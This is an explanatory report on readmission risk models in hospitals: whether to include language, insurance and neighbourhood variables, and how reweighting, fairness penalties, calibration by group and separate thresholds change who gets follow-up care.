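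Paulus and Kent argue that the choice of variables should depend on the decision. A doctor and patient deciding whether the patient should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, both want the most accurate estimate of the patient's risk. Paulus and Kent call this a *non-polar* decision. A decision is *polar* when a person benefits from a prediction in one particular direction, whatever their true risk. For example, loan applicants want the bank to predict a low risk of default, while people who could benefit from a scarce service want a high score. Paulus and Kent's examples of such services include organ transplants and disease management programmes.

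For non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent would include race whenever it adds important information the other variables lack. For polar decisions, one approach they describe uses only well-established causes of the outcome. They consider it unethical to decide on loans using race, or a stand-in for race with no clear causal link to default, even if this makes the predictions much more accurate. They think similar principles should apply to rationing health care.

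Follow-up calls are polar when a hospital can't call everyone. Raising a patient's score because she has limited English proficiency moves her ahead of an English speaker with the same recorded illness. This is easier to defend than using race, because a language barrier can plausibly cause a return to hospital, for example if a patient takes both her old and her new water tablets. But the evidence is too mixed to treat language as a well-established cause of returns everywhere. Neighbourhood income is harder to justify because it could easily be a proxy for race.

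One score can serve both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent give the example of kidney function equations, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. Similarly, a readmission score could help a patient and her doctor decide whether she is ready to go home, and the hospital could then use it to rank her against other patients for a nurse's call. A hospital worried about penalties could also misuse the score to avoid patients who are likely to return. In that case, a higher score for patients with LEP would harm them.

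### How much do social variables improve predictions?

Language and social variables improve predictions very little in most of the studies that have tested them. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, linked MIMIC-IV to three public databases on local income, education, housing, transport and access to care. They studied 54,380 hospital admissions of adults who had been in intensive care. For 30-day readmission, the AUC was 0.57 with the community data alone, 0.67 with coded clinical data alone, and 0.67 with both. The team also found no gain in All of Us, a research dataset from more than 35 American hospitals.

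The table compares these results with those for LACE and HOSPITAL. The last row comes from a study that Belouali and colleagues cite. It was done in safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients.

| Patients and model | Social information added | AUC without it | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, intensive care patients | Community data | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All of Us, national sample | Community data | 0.60 | 0.60 |
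| Maryland, LACE inputs | County data and diagnosis codes for social problems | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Chicago, HOSPITAL score | Census data on small areas | 0.735 | 0.713 |
| Urban safety-net system, LACE | Neighbourhood deprivation and personal details, including homelessness, learning barriers and language preference | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The safety-net study is the only one in the table known to have added each patient's own language preference. It added several other variables at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much language contributed.

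When Belouali and colleagues added county data to their Maryland model, the false negative rate stayed at about 27% and the false positive rate fell from 43.1% to 41.8%. Among 1,000 patients, the model would find no more readmissions but would raise about a dozen fewer false alarms. These error rates give a better idea of the benefit than the paper's estimate that the 0.01 gain in AUC would mean 3,166 more patients classified correctly and savings of about $5.4 million a year. That estimate wrongly treats the AUC as the share of patients a model classifies correctly. The full set of social variables did improve the AUC more for Black patients than for White patients, narrowing the gap from 0.013 to 0.006.

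*Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger improvement, from 0.68 to 0.79, after adding area data to clinical data. But the gain may come from a change of method, because 0.68 is also the paper's result for logistic regression, while 0.79 comes from XGBoost, which is more flexible. A fair test would compare XGBoost with and without the area data.

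So far, adding social information about individual patients has made little difference. Hobensack, Davoudi and Topaz (2023), in *Do social determinants of health documented in clinical notes improve hospital prediction*, studied 86,866 episodes of home care in New York. They used software to find mentions of problems such as food insecurity and poor housing in clinicians' notes. When they added this information to their best model, its positive predictive value rose from 53% to 55%, but its false negative rate also rose, from 32% to 37%. Simply raising the model's threshold could produce a similar trade-off. Hobensack, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the influence of social risk factors on machine learning model performance*, again found only a modest effect.

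Studies of heart patients had similar results. *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors* obtained its best predictions for heart attack patients by adding social factors from notes to the HOSPITAL variables, but the AUCs of all its models were between 0.635 and 0.669. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes* added personal and area data to models for heart failure and found small changes.

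Yang and colleagues conclude that community data can still make predictions fairer for particular groups. They compared the best models with and without these data in patients with diabetes, measuring calibration error, the false positive rate and the share of patients correctly identified. The table adds up their results across three outcomes, including readmission, for a total of 81 comparisons per group.

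| Patients with diabetes | Significant improvements | Significant deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3 |
| Black | 7 | 7 |
| Over 75 | 5 | 1 |
| Female | 3 | 1 |
| Non-English-speaking | 3 | 2 |

At the 5% level the team used, chance alone would produce about four significant results in 81 comparisons. Non-English speakers had five, two of them for the worse. This is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap, but it gives little reason to expect community data to make a model fairer for patients with LEP. The results for patients over 75 are more encouraging.

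### Why can a neighbourhood average misdescribe a patient?

Most of these studies gave every patient in an area the same values. These values often come from the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which combines 17 indicators of income, employment, education, housing and household characteristics. According to *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*, poverty, income and education have the most weight. The index ranks American block groups, areas with 600 to 3,000 residents, from least to most deprived.

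Readmissions rise with deprivation. Amy Kind, who led a revision of the index, reports in the interview *Residents of Disadvantaged Neighborhoods At Increased Risk of Hospital Readmission* that the 30-day readmission rate rose from 22% to 27% as deprivation increased within the most disadvantaged 15% of neighbourhoods.

Adding the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) did not clearly improve a readmission model in Philadelphia. *Effects of neighborhood-level data on performance and algorithmic equity* (2021) compared the model with and without the ADI in 1,316 heart failure patients. The Brier score (average squared error) was 0.13 without the ADI. Adding it did not significantly change the score or the small difference between White patients (0.12) and other patients (0.13). The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it was small and the Brier score is not very sensitive. If about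 15% of patients returned, a model that assigned every patient a 15% risk would also score about 0.13.

A real difference between groups can add little to a model. Suppose patients with LEP have a 22% risk of returning and English speakers have a 15% risk. In one area 40% of patients have LEP, and in another 5% do. A model given only the patient's area will make these predictions.

| Patient | Actual risk | Predicted risk |
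|---|---|---|
| LEP, first area | 22% | 17.8% |
| English speaker, first area | 15% | 17.8% |
| LEP, second area | 22% | 15.4% |
| English speaker, second area | 15% | 15.4% |

Both averages are correct, but a seven-percentage-point difference between patients has become a difference of less than three points between areas. The English speaker in the first area also gets a higher score than the patient with LEP in the second, although the English speaker's risk is lower.

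This probably explains the Chicago result better than Obuobi and colleagues' conclusion that HOSPITAL already captures social disadvantage. They based that conclusion on patients from worse-off areas tending to have higher scores, but the social variables explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, so the score can't reflect much of what those variables measured. Half the patients lived in areas where at most 0.6% of people had limited English. In the Boston study, one of the three databases gave only 56 different sets of values for all the patients.

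Area data describe conditions that neighbours share, such as the lack of a nearby pharmacy or bus route, which affects everyone without a car. But these data are a poor substitute for asking a patient which language she speaks or whether she can afford her drugs.

### Should Medicare adjust its penalties for poverty?

Whether to adjust hospital penalties for poverty is a separate question, because the adjustment affects how much money a hospital loses, not which patients it calls. Suppose poor patients return 18% of the time and other patients 15%, at every hospital. A hospital where 60% of patients are poor will have a readmission rate of 16.8%, and one where 10% are poor will have a rate of 15.3%. Without an adjustment, the first could lose money because it treats more poor patients. But poor patients may return more often because the hospitals that serve them give worse care. Adjusting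 for poverty would then build that worse care into the expected rate, and those hospitals would have less reason to improve.

Both explanations have some support. In Kind's study, patients from more deprived neighbourhoods returned more often than otherwise similar patients at the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation. 2 Minute Medicine's *Residents of disadvantaged neighborhoods who are discharged from safety net hospitals* summarises another study, in which readmission was linked to the patient's neighbourhood and, more strongly, to how far the hospital served as a safety net. Obuobi and colleagues cite research that attributes half of the difference between the hospitals with the highest and lowest readmission rates to patient characteristics beyond a hospital's control, but also a study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status made no difference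 to estimated rates.

Improved prediction is the wrong test for including social variables, because they can change how hospitals compare even when they barely improve prediction. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* found that a model of seven-day readmissions had an AUC of 0.64 with or without these factors. In the example above, adding poverty would also barely improve the AUC, because the two groups' risks differ by only three points. But it would change the comparison between the two hospitals by 1.5 points, because poor patients are concentrated in one of them.

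As a compromise, Medicare has since fiscal year 2019 sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who have both Medicare and Medicaid, a sign of low income, and compared each hospital with the median of its group. If a hospital has 4% more readmissions than expected and its group's median is 3% more, only the difference of 1 percentage point counts towards the penalty. The adjustment does not change the estimates of patients' risk, so it does not hide higher readmission rates at hospitals that serve poorer patients.

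Obuobi and colleagues report that Medicare penalised fewer safety-net hospitals after the change. That protects their budgets, but it doesn't show that patients got better care. If care is poor throughout a group, a hospital compared only with others in that group can avoid a penalty for poor care.

Medicare could also measure equity directly. HCPLive's *Few Hospitals Achieve Equitable Readmissions by Race, Insurance* describes a study by Katherine Nash and colleagues that used Medicare data from July 2018 to June 2019. The study counted a hospital as equitable if the disadvantaged group's readmission rate was at or below the national median and differed only slightly from the rate for the hospital's other patients. Among eligible hospitals, 17% met both conditions for patients with both Medicare and Medicaid, and 30% did for Black patients.

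The low figures are partly a result of the method, because about half of hospitals must fail the first condition if the median is the one for the disadvantaged group itself. The hospitals that passed by race treated a slightly smaller share of Black patients than those that failed (7.6% against 9.3%). Hospitals with high overall quality ratings were a little more likely to pass by race (odds ratio 1.14), but the study found no such link for insurance. A good general rating is therefore weak evidence that a hospital serves its poorer patients equally well.

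### Predicting, auditing or choosing the help

If nurses call patients with high scores, including language in the model should help patients with limited English proficiency wherever local data show that they return more often than their other characteristics suggest. If staff use high scores to withhold something, such as a planned operation, including language works against these patients. Where uninsured patients avoid the hospital, including insurance status lowers their scores, so they may not get a call.

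A hospital can also collect these variables for other purposes and leave them out of the score.

| Variable | Predicting returns | Auditing the model | Choosing the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred language | If local data show a reliable difference and a high score brings help | Yes | Interpreter, translated instructions |
| Insurance | Risky where uninsured patients avoid care | Yes | Help with the cost of drugs and appointments |
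| Neighbourhood index | Little benefit in most studies | Yes, as a rough grouping | A prompt to ask the patient |
| Housing, food or transport problems | Little benefit so far | Where staff record them reliably | Referral to the right service |

Auditors need these variables even when the model doesn't use them. Yang and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues at UC Davis, used area data to define groups for an audit. Their model had higher false positive rates among patients from areas with low incomes, less schooling and more commuting by public transport. A rough measure does less harm in an audit than in a score, because it can make a gap between groups harder to detect but doesn't directly change who gets a call.

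Social information may be most useful for deciding what help to give a patient. Hobensack and colleagues suggest that its clinical value may lie in alerting staff to a patient's problems rather than in predicting hospital stays. The hypothetical patient with heart failure needs an interpreter for her call on the third day even if including her language in the model doesn't change her risk score.

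Hospitals still have to find the patients who need each kind of help, and their methods can also miss more patients in some groups than in others. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* tested two ways of identifying emergency patients who would need social services within 30 days. The predictive model missed 30% of the White patients who needed them, 41% of the Black patients and 64% of the Hispanic patients. A screening questionnaire, which asked patients directly, missed 32% of White patients, 63% of Black patients and 72% of Hispanic patients who needed services.

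## What happens when developers try to close the gaps?

Developers can usually shrink a gap between groups once they have measured it, but often partly by making predictions worse for some patients. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found only 20 eligible studies from 2010 to 2023 that dealt with bias in models built on health records. Fifteen of these tried to reduce the bias, and 12 of the 15 reported better performance afterwards. The true success rate is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a correction that worked. Eight of the 20 studies used only general performance measures, such as accuracy, which can hide differences between groups. No health system was using any of the models.

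Developers can sometimes use simpler remedies than the methods below. Retraining on local data narrowed the racial gaps in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, and Obermeyer and colleagues changed the predicted outcome. The methods below keep the same data and outcome but change how the model learns or how the hospital uses its scores. Only one of the studies described here, a Stanford study of training penalties, involved predicting readmission. The others concern pain after surgery, admission from the emergency department, hospital stays among people with diabetes and dropping out of opioid treatment, so their results may not apply to readmissions or emergency revisits.

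### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some patients count for more than others while the model learns. The usual formula gives each patient a weight based on their group and outcome:

*w* = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is how common the combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have LEP. Twenty of the patients with LEP return, as do 90 of the other 900. A patient with LEP who returned gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.11 / 0.02, or 0.55.

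| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP, returned | 20 | 0.55 | 11 |
| LEP, did not return | 80 | 1.11 | 89 |
| English speaker, returned | 90 | 1.10 | 99 |
| English speaker, did not return | 810 | 0.99 | 801 |

In the weighted data, 11% of each group return, although the rates before reweighting were 20% for patients with LEP and 10% for other patients. If the difference is real, this harms patients with LEP, because the model will give them an average score of about 11%, well below their actual rate. Leaving language out of the inputs does not avoid the problem, because a variable that predicts returns only through its link to language will stop predicting them in the weighted data.

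The same reweighting can help when the recorded difference is false. In the earlier insurance example, 20% of each group needed hospital care again, but only 12% of the uninsured and 18% of the insured returned. Reweighting gives each returning uninsured patient a weight of 1.25 and each returning insured patient 0.83, so the model learns a rate of 15% for both groups. That is still below the true 20%, but equally ill patients now get equal scores. Developers therefore have to decide whether a difference in return rates is real before choosing this method, and they cannot determine that from the training data.

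Reweighting by this formula also does not make up for a group's small size. It changes only the balance within the group between patients who returned and those who did not, so the 100 patients with LEP still have a total weight of 100.

### A trial by language, for pain after surgery

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* is one of the few studies to test a bias correction across language groups. It used the records of 14,263 orthopaedic surgery patients at a University of Florida hospital between 2011 and 2019. The model predicted whether a patient's average pain score on the day after surgery would be above 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. A hospital could use the prediction to offer a nerve block to someone who would not ordinarily get one, so a patient would usually benefit from being flagged, as with follow-up calls.

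Only 229 of the patients did not speak English. The researchers divided each rate for these patients by the rate for English speakers and counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, a range borrowed from hiring. They then reweighted the data by language and retrained the model.

| Ratio of non-English speakers to English speakers | Original model | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with high pain whom the model identified (equal opportunity) | 0.91 | 1.35 |
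| Share of patients with low pain whom the model flagged (false positive rate) | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |

Reweighting created a gap by moving all three ratios from within the limits to outside them.

The original model passed the test but missed a larger share of non-English speakers with high pain than of English speakers with high pain. It identified 82% of the English speakers, and the ratio of 0.91 means that it identified about 75% of the non-English speakers, so its false negative rates were 18% and roughly 25%. Chance could explain that difference, because only 120 non-English speakers had high pain, but the test would have passed even a model that missed 34% of them. When the researchers looked at combinations of characteristics, the model fell outside the limits for non-English-speaking women, identifying a smaller share of those with high pain than it did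 among English-speaking men.

After reweighting, the new gap favoured non-English speakers, although the paper describes the results as a deterioration for them. The model identified a larger share of non-English speakers with high pain than of English speakers with high pain, and it raised far fewer false alarms for non-English speakers. It cannot have identified more than 100% of the non-English speakers with high pain, so the ratio of 1.35 between the two shares means that it identified at most 74% of the English speakers with high pain, down from 82%. By the same reasoning, the false positive rate for non-English speakers was at most 29%, down from about 45%.

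Changes this large are hard to explain with the formula above. Applied to the study's counts, it gives English speakers weights of 0.998 and 1.004, which would hardly alter their predictions. Non-English speakers would get 1.16 if they had high pain and 0.82 if they did not. According to the paper, the weights depended on the number of patients in each group, so the researchers may have given the small group a much larger weight than this formula would. A model that relies heavily on 229 people can fit their peculiarities instead of patterns that hold for new patients. Such overfitting, or luck, seems a likelier explanation for the large improvement than a real gain in predicting their pain.

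It is also unclear whether the groups should have had equal rates of high pain. Staff recorded high pain for 52% of non-English speakers and 61% of English speakers. Correcting for this difference would be right if some non-English speakers reported less pain because nobody interpreted for them, but wrong if they really had less pain, perhaps because they were older. The study did not test either explanation.

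Reweighting by neighbourhood deprivation narrowed the gap between neighbourhoods but made the racial gap worse. Before any correction, the false positive rate for non-White patients was 1.36 times the rate for White patients. After reweighting, this ratio was still outside the limits, and the ratio of the shares of patients flagged in each racial group had moved outside them too. The model may have relied more on race and on variables linked to it once deprivation predicted less. Reweighting by race reduced the racial gap. The researchers did not try to correct for two characteristics together because this would have produced too many small groups.

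A different change to the data had a milder effect in the same health system. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, used information such as housing and insurance to predict whether 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes would have a hospital stay within a year. One of their corrections alters the input values so that they reveal less about a patient's race. After this correction, the false negative rate for Black patients was 1.07 times the rate for White patients, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. But the preprint has "xx" where the original ratio should be, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed it.

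### Penalising unfairness during training

A model normally learns by minimising its loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the outcomes. A developer can add a fairness penalty, so that the model minimises:

loss + λ*R*

Here *R* measures the difference between groups, and λ (lambda) sets how much that difference matters. In a simple version, *R* is the sum of the squared differences between each group's average score and the overall average. For the 1,000 patients above, a model that predicts 20% for patients with LEP and 10% for everyone else has an *R* of 0.09² + 0.01², or 0.0082. The next table compares this model with one that predicts 11% for everyone.

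| | Predicts 20% and 10% | Predicts 11% for all |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (log loss) | 0.3426 | 0.3465 |
| Penalty when λ = 1 | 0.0082 | 0 |
| Total when λ = 0 | 0.3426 | 0.3465 |
| Total when λ = 1 | 0.3508 | 0.3465 |

Without a penalty, training selects the first model because it fits the data better, but with λ at 1 it selects the second. A strong penalty on average scores can therefore erase a real difference, just as reweighting does. Other penalties compare only patients with the same outcome. For equal opportunity, *R* compares the groups' scores only among patients who returned, so the groups' overall average scores can still differ.

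In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested six fairness penalties at ten strengths. They predicted 30-day readmission and long stays for 198,644 Stanford patients and 8.1 million people in an American insurance database. They also predicted deaths at Stanford and in a set of intensive care records. They compared patients by age, sex and race, but not by language. The insurance data did not include race, so their results on race and readmission come only from Stanford.

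Before any penalty, the AUC for readmission was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the other groups, although calibration was good in all of them. Penalties for unequal opportunity or unequal odds lowered performance within almost every group and usually worsened calibration. Stronger penalties lowered performance further. If a hospital can make only a fixed number of calls and its model ranks patients less well within every group, it will generally reach fewer of the patients who will return.

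Penalties on overall score differences had more varied effects. One was a notable exception, raising the AUC from 0.66 to 0.69 for Black patients, the group for whom the model had worked worst. But Pfohl and colleagues tested their models on a tenth of the patients. That tenth would have included only about 45 readmitted Black patients, so a gain of 0.03 could easily disappear in another sample.

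Pfohl and colleagues penalised unequal opportunity between men and women in the Stanford readmission model, but the strongest penalty increased the measured gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069. The same kind of penalty applied to age almost eliminated differences in scores between age groups, but the AUC fell sharply in all of them. A model can satisfy a strong penalty by giving nearly everyone the same score, and this may be close to what happened here. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that training with a fixed limit on the gap, instead of a penalty, might reduce accuracy less.

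### Correcting calibration by group

Another approach adjusts the original model's scores without changing the model itself. The developer sorts each group's scores into bands and compares the average score in each band with the share of patients who returned. If patients with LEP in one band have an average score of 15% but 20% return, the developer raises their scores by about five percentage points. The developer then repeats the check, because changing one group's scores can affect another group that overlaps with it, and stops when every difference is within a set tolerance.

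This keeps a real difference between groups that reweighting would erase, but it also keeps a false one. The table shows the average scores each method would produce in the two earlier examples if group membership were the only information available.

| Method | LEP and English speakers (true risks 20% and 10%) | Uninsured and insured (recorded returns 12% and 18%, true need 20% in both) |
|---|---|---|
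| Reweighting | 11% and 11% | 15% and 15% |
| Strong penalty on average scores | About 11% and 11% | About 15% and 15% |
| Calibration by group | 20% and 10% | 12% and 18% |

Reweighting has much the same effect here as leaving the group variable out of a model, and calibrating by group has much the same effect as including it. Developers who use either correction therefore still have to decide whether a model should use language or insurance.

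*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration by group on 160,016 visits to a general emergency department in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's one. The models predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient, not whether a patient sent home would return. The team corrected either for race, ethnicity and gender separately or for combined groups such as Asian men. They also tested a method that aims to lower the false negative rate in the group where it is highest while keeping the model accurate overall. The results below are averages across the combined groups.

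| | No correction | Characteristics separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, general department | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children's department | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, general department | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At the children's department, correcting for combinations lowered the average false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original in every case. These results are better than the Stanford team's with penalties, perhaps because neither method is designed to make the groups equal. Calibration by group only brings scores closer to the recorded outcomes, and the second method does not reward a model for doing worse in groups where it already works well.

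The gains are less certain for the smallest groups. American Indian and Alaska Native men made about 0.1% of the visits to the general department. Their calibration error fell from 0.119 with separate corrections to 0.097 with combined ones, but the intervals (0.060 to 0.163 and 0.033 to 0.159) largely overlap. Lett and colleagues report a P value below .001 for this change, but they calculated it across 100 random splits of the same records. It therefore shows that the result was repeatable in those records, not that it would hold for new patients.

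Admission is also a decision by staff. In the general department's data, doctors admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. Age and illness may account for much of that difference, but if unequal treatment accounts for some of it, a model calibrated by race will reproduce that inequality. Lett and colleagues could not sensibly have added language to this test, because the general department's records come from MIMIC-IV, which has language only for admitted patients. Whether a patient had a recorded language would largely have revealed whether they were admitted.

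A hospital that tried to calibrate a readmission model for patients with LEP would soon have too little data to correct each risk band separately. A sample the size of Barwise and colleagues' 1,027 patients is enough to estimate an overall return rate to within about two percentage points, so the hospital could raise or lower all these patients' scores together. But if the patients were spread evenly over ten bands, each band would have about 100, and a return rate of 20% would have a margin of error of eight points. A five-point correction in one band could be entirely noise, and the margin is much wider than the one-point tolerance Lett and colleagues set.

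### Setting a separate threshold for each group

A hospital that buys its model from a software company may be unable to retrain it, but it can still set separate thresholds for flagging patients in different groups. It can lower the threshold for a group whose returning patients the model misses too often, or raise it for another group, until the error rates match.

The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients with the same return rate shows a drawback of closing a gap. The model gave a 40% risk to 200 English speakers and 100 patients with LEP, and a much lower risk to everyone else. Suppose the hospital can make only 300 calls and wants to miss the same share of returning patients in both groups.

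| | One threshold | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers called | 200 | 125 |
| Patients with LEP called | 100 | 175 |
| Returning English speakers reached | 80 of 160 | 50 of 160 |
| Returning patients with LEP reached | 40 of 160 | 50 of 160 |
| All returning patients reached | 120 | 100 |

The false negative rates are now both 69%, but the hospital reaches 20 fewer returning patients. To reach 10 more patients with LEP, it has stopped calling 75 English speakers with a 40% risk. It also has to pick 75 patients at random from the 900 with LEP who have the same score. If 100 of those 900 are at high risk but lack the diagnoses to show it, the hospital will call only about eight of them.

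The largest recent trial of separate thresholds, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026), studied 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction with drugs such as methadone. The models predicted which patients would drop out early, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69, similar to those of many readmission models. Without correction, the false positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. The team compared reweighting, separate thresholds and constrained training, which sets a limit on the gap and retrains the model repeatedly with new weights until the gap is close to that limit. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points.

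| Correction | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Constrained training | 1.1 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

The gap in the original models was much larger than the difference in outcomes, which was 7 percentage points (60% of Black patients' episodes ended in early dropout, compared with 53% of White patients' episodes). When many scores are close to the threshold, a small difference between groups can put far more of one group above it. Removing race and the other demographic variables from the inputs hardly affected overall accuracy, but it did not close the gaps.

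All three corrections appeared to work well, but Wang and colleagues report that gaps often closed because at least one group did worse. Separate thresholds lowered the false positive rate for Black patients and raised it for White patients, though in some cases it rose for both. For the neural network, separate thresholds left most of the gap. The team suggest that its scores were too close to 0 or 1 for changing the threshold to make much difference.

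The direction of the original gap matters more than its size, because the uncorrected models also identified a larger share (by 22 to 25 points) of the Black patients who did drop out. A higher threshold for Black patients reduces false alarms but causes the model to miss more of those who will leave treatment. If a flag brings counselling or help with transport, as the team intend, equal error rates can mean less help for Black patients who need it.

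The same thing could happen with readmission. A Maryland hospital could close the gaps in LACE's error rates by raising the threshold for patients from low-income areas. It would then call fewer of these patients, even though they return more often than others and those it had been flagging returned at about the same rate as other flagged patients.

Separate thresholds and constrained training can also involve chance. When no fixed pair of thresholds makes the error rates match exactly, the software may choose between two thresholds at random. Constrained training produces several models and picks among them at random. Two patients with identical records could therefore get different results, which a nurse would find hard to explain.

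For language, all these corrections depend on the preferred language field. Reweighting and penalties need it only in the training data, but calibration by group and separate thresholds need it each time the hospital scores a patient. If a hospital's language records were no better than those in the 2017 Toronto audit, more than a third of the patients with LEP whom a lower threshold was meant to help would not receive it.

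## Does a fairer score lead to fairer care?

There is little evidence that fairer readmission scores lead to fairer care. Researchers have tested most corrections only on past records, and Wang and colleagues found no study of how the four readmission models in their checklist affected clinical decisions. After a model flags a patient, the hospital has to find her a place in a follow-up programme, staff have to act on the flag, and the help has to work in her language. If any of these steps works less well for one group, a fairer score may change little. The most direct evidence on language comes from hospitals that changed the care itself, for example by putting interpreter telephones beside patients' beds.

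### Equal flags, unequal help

Suppose a well-calibrated model flags 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 patients with limited English proficiency (LEP), all with a 30% risk of returning. Nurses have time for 1,000 calls, so the hospital assigns 500 to each group. A useful conversation lowers a patient's risk by a fifth, the reduction Alkayali and colleagues assumed for follow-up. Nurses have a useful conversation with 80% of the English speakers they call. If the nurses speak only English, that figure falls to 20% for patients with LEP, mostly those with a relative who can interpret.

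| | English speakers | Patients with LEP, calls in English | Patients with LEP, calls with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would return without help | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Called | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Had a useful conversation | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Returns prevented | 24 | 6 | 24 |

If the hospital calls only in English, English speakers get four times the benefit, even though it flags and calls both groups equally. An audit would probably miss this because 27.6% of flagged English speakers and 29.4% of flagged patients with LEP would return, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

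Raising the scores of patients with LEP would not solve the problem. If the hospital moved 100 calls from English speakers to patients with LEP, it would prevent about 26 returns in total instead of 30. If it used interpreters and kept the equal split, it would prevent 48. Interpreted calls would probably take longer, but even if each took 50% longer, nurses could make 800 calls in the same time and prevent about 38 returns.

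The figures in this example are invented, but there is evidence that patients often don't get help in their own language. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* found that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received personalised written instructions in that language. It adds that studies of post-discharge support programmes have historically excluded these patients.

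Telephone help may also work less well across a language barrier. *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency* compared 587 adults with LEP and similar English speakers who could call a nurse advice line in the American Midwest. Calls for patients with LEP were longer and more often made by someone else on their behalf. Patients with LEP followed the nurse's advice 60.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for English speakers. Nurses more often advised patients with LEP to seek urgent care, which may be harder advice to follow. The study was observational and covered calls that patients chose to make, so it can't show that language caused the difference or that follow-up calls would have the same problem.

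Staff also decide which flags to act on. In the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors' decisions about whom to enrol corrected little of the bias. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* found that clinicians' responses depended on the type of alert, and that patients in different racial groups got different types. Black patients were more likely than White patients to have alerts about managing a chronic disease rather than about preventive care (relative risk ratio 1.31). Unequal response rates can therefore be hard to interpret, because they could differ by race even if clinicians treated each type of alert the same way for everyone.

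### Risk of returning and benefit from help

A readmission model estimates how likely a patient is to return. A hospital with few places also needs to know how much its help would change that:

benefit = risk without help − risk with help

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a 50% risk of returning, and a nurse's call would lower it to 48%. Another patient has heart failure and a 20% risk, and a call that fixes a problem with her water tablets would lower it to 12%. A hospital that ranks patients by risk will call the patient with cancer first, although a call would reduce the other patient's risk by four times as many percentage points.

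Hospitals often use risk as a stand-in for benefit. UC Davis Health built its model to find patients who "may benefit" from care management but, as Gupta and colleagues explain, trained it to predict hospital stays and emergency visits. Using risk this way is reasonable if care management lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because patients at the highest risk then gain the most. It works badly if care management is much less effective for some patients than for others.

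Benefit is harder to predict than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a call. The hospital has to compare similar patients who did and did not get help, and the comparison is most reliable when help was assigned at random. In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) attempted this for homelessness services, using past records to estimate which service was most likely to stop each household from needing help again within two years. Households with health problems did best in long-term supportive housing, and families with children did best in short-term rentals. In simulations, rules for prioritising households reduced homelessness overall and narrowed some gaps between groups. These results depend on the estimates being right, because the simulations did not change the services anyone received.

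Ranking by benefit can be unfair too. In the example with calls only in English, an average call lowers an English speaker's risk by 4.8 percentage points and the risk of a patient with LEP by 1.2. A hospital that ranked patients by benefit would give all 1,000 calls to English speakers. It would prevent 48 returns, the same number as if it provided interpreters and split the calls equally between the two groups, but patients with LEP would get no help. The hospital should ask why a group would benefit less before it moves help elsewhere.

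### A proposal to rank patients by what a longer stay would do

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the decision to send a patient home. The paper starts from the fact that a hospital sees only what happens after the stay a patient actually had. If it always sends one group home by the fourth day, it never learns whether a sixth day would have helped them. A model trained on those records can stay wrong about the group no matter how often the hospital retrains it.

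Liu and colleagues study a *discharge-up-to policy*. Each day, the hospital sets a target for how many patients should remain, then discharges patients until it reaches that target, starting with those who would gain least from staying. Under a fixed threshold, the hospital instead sends patients home once their predicted risk falls below a certain level.

The paper's illustrative risk curves show how this differs from ranking by risk. Patient A has been in hospital for two days and patient B for one, and both have a 45% risk of readmission if they leave now. Another day would lower A's risk to 14% but B's only to 23%. If one of them has to leave, the policy sends B home.

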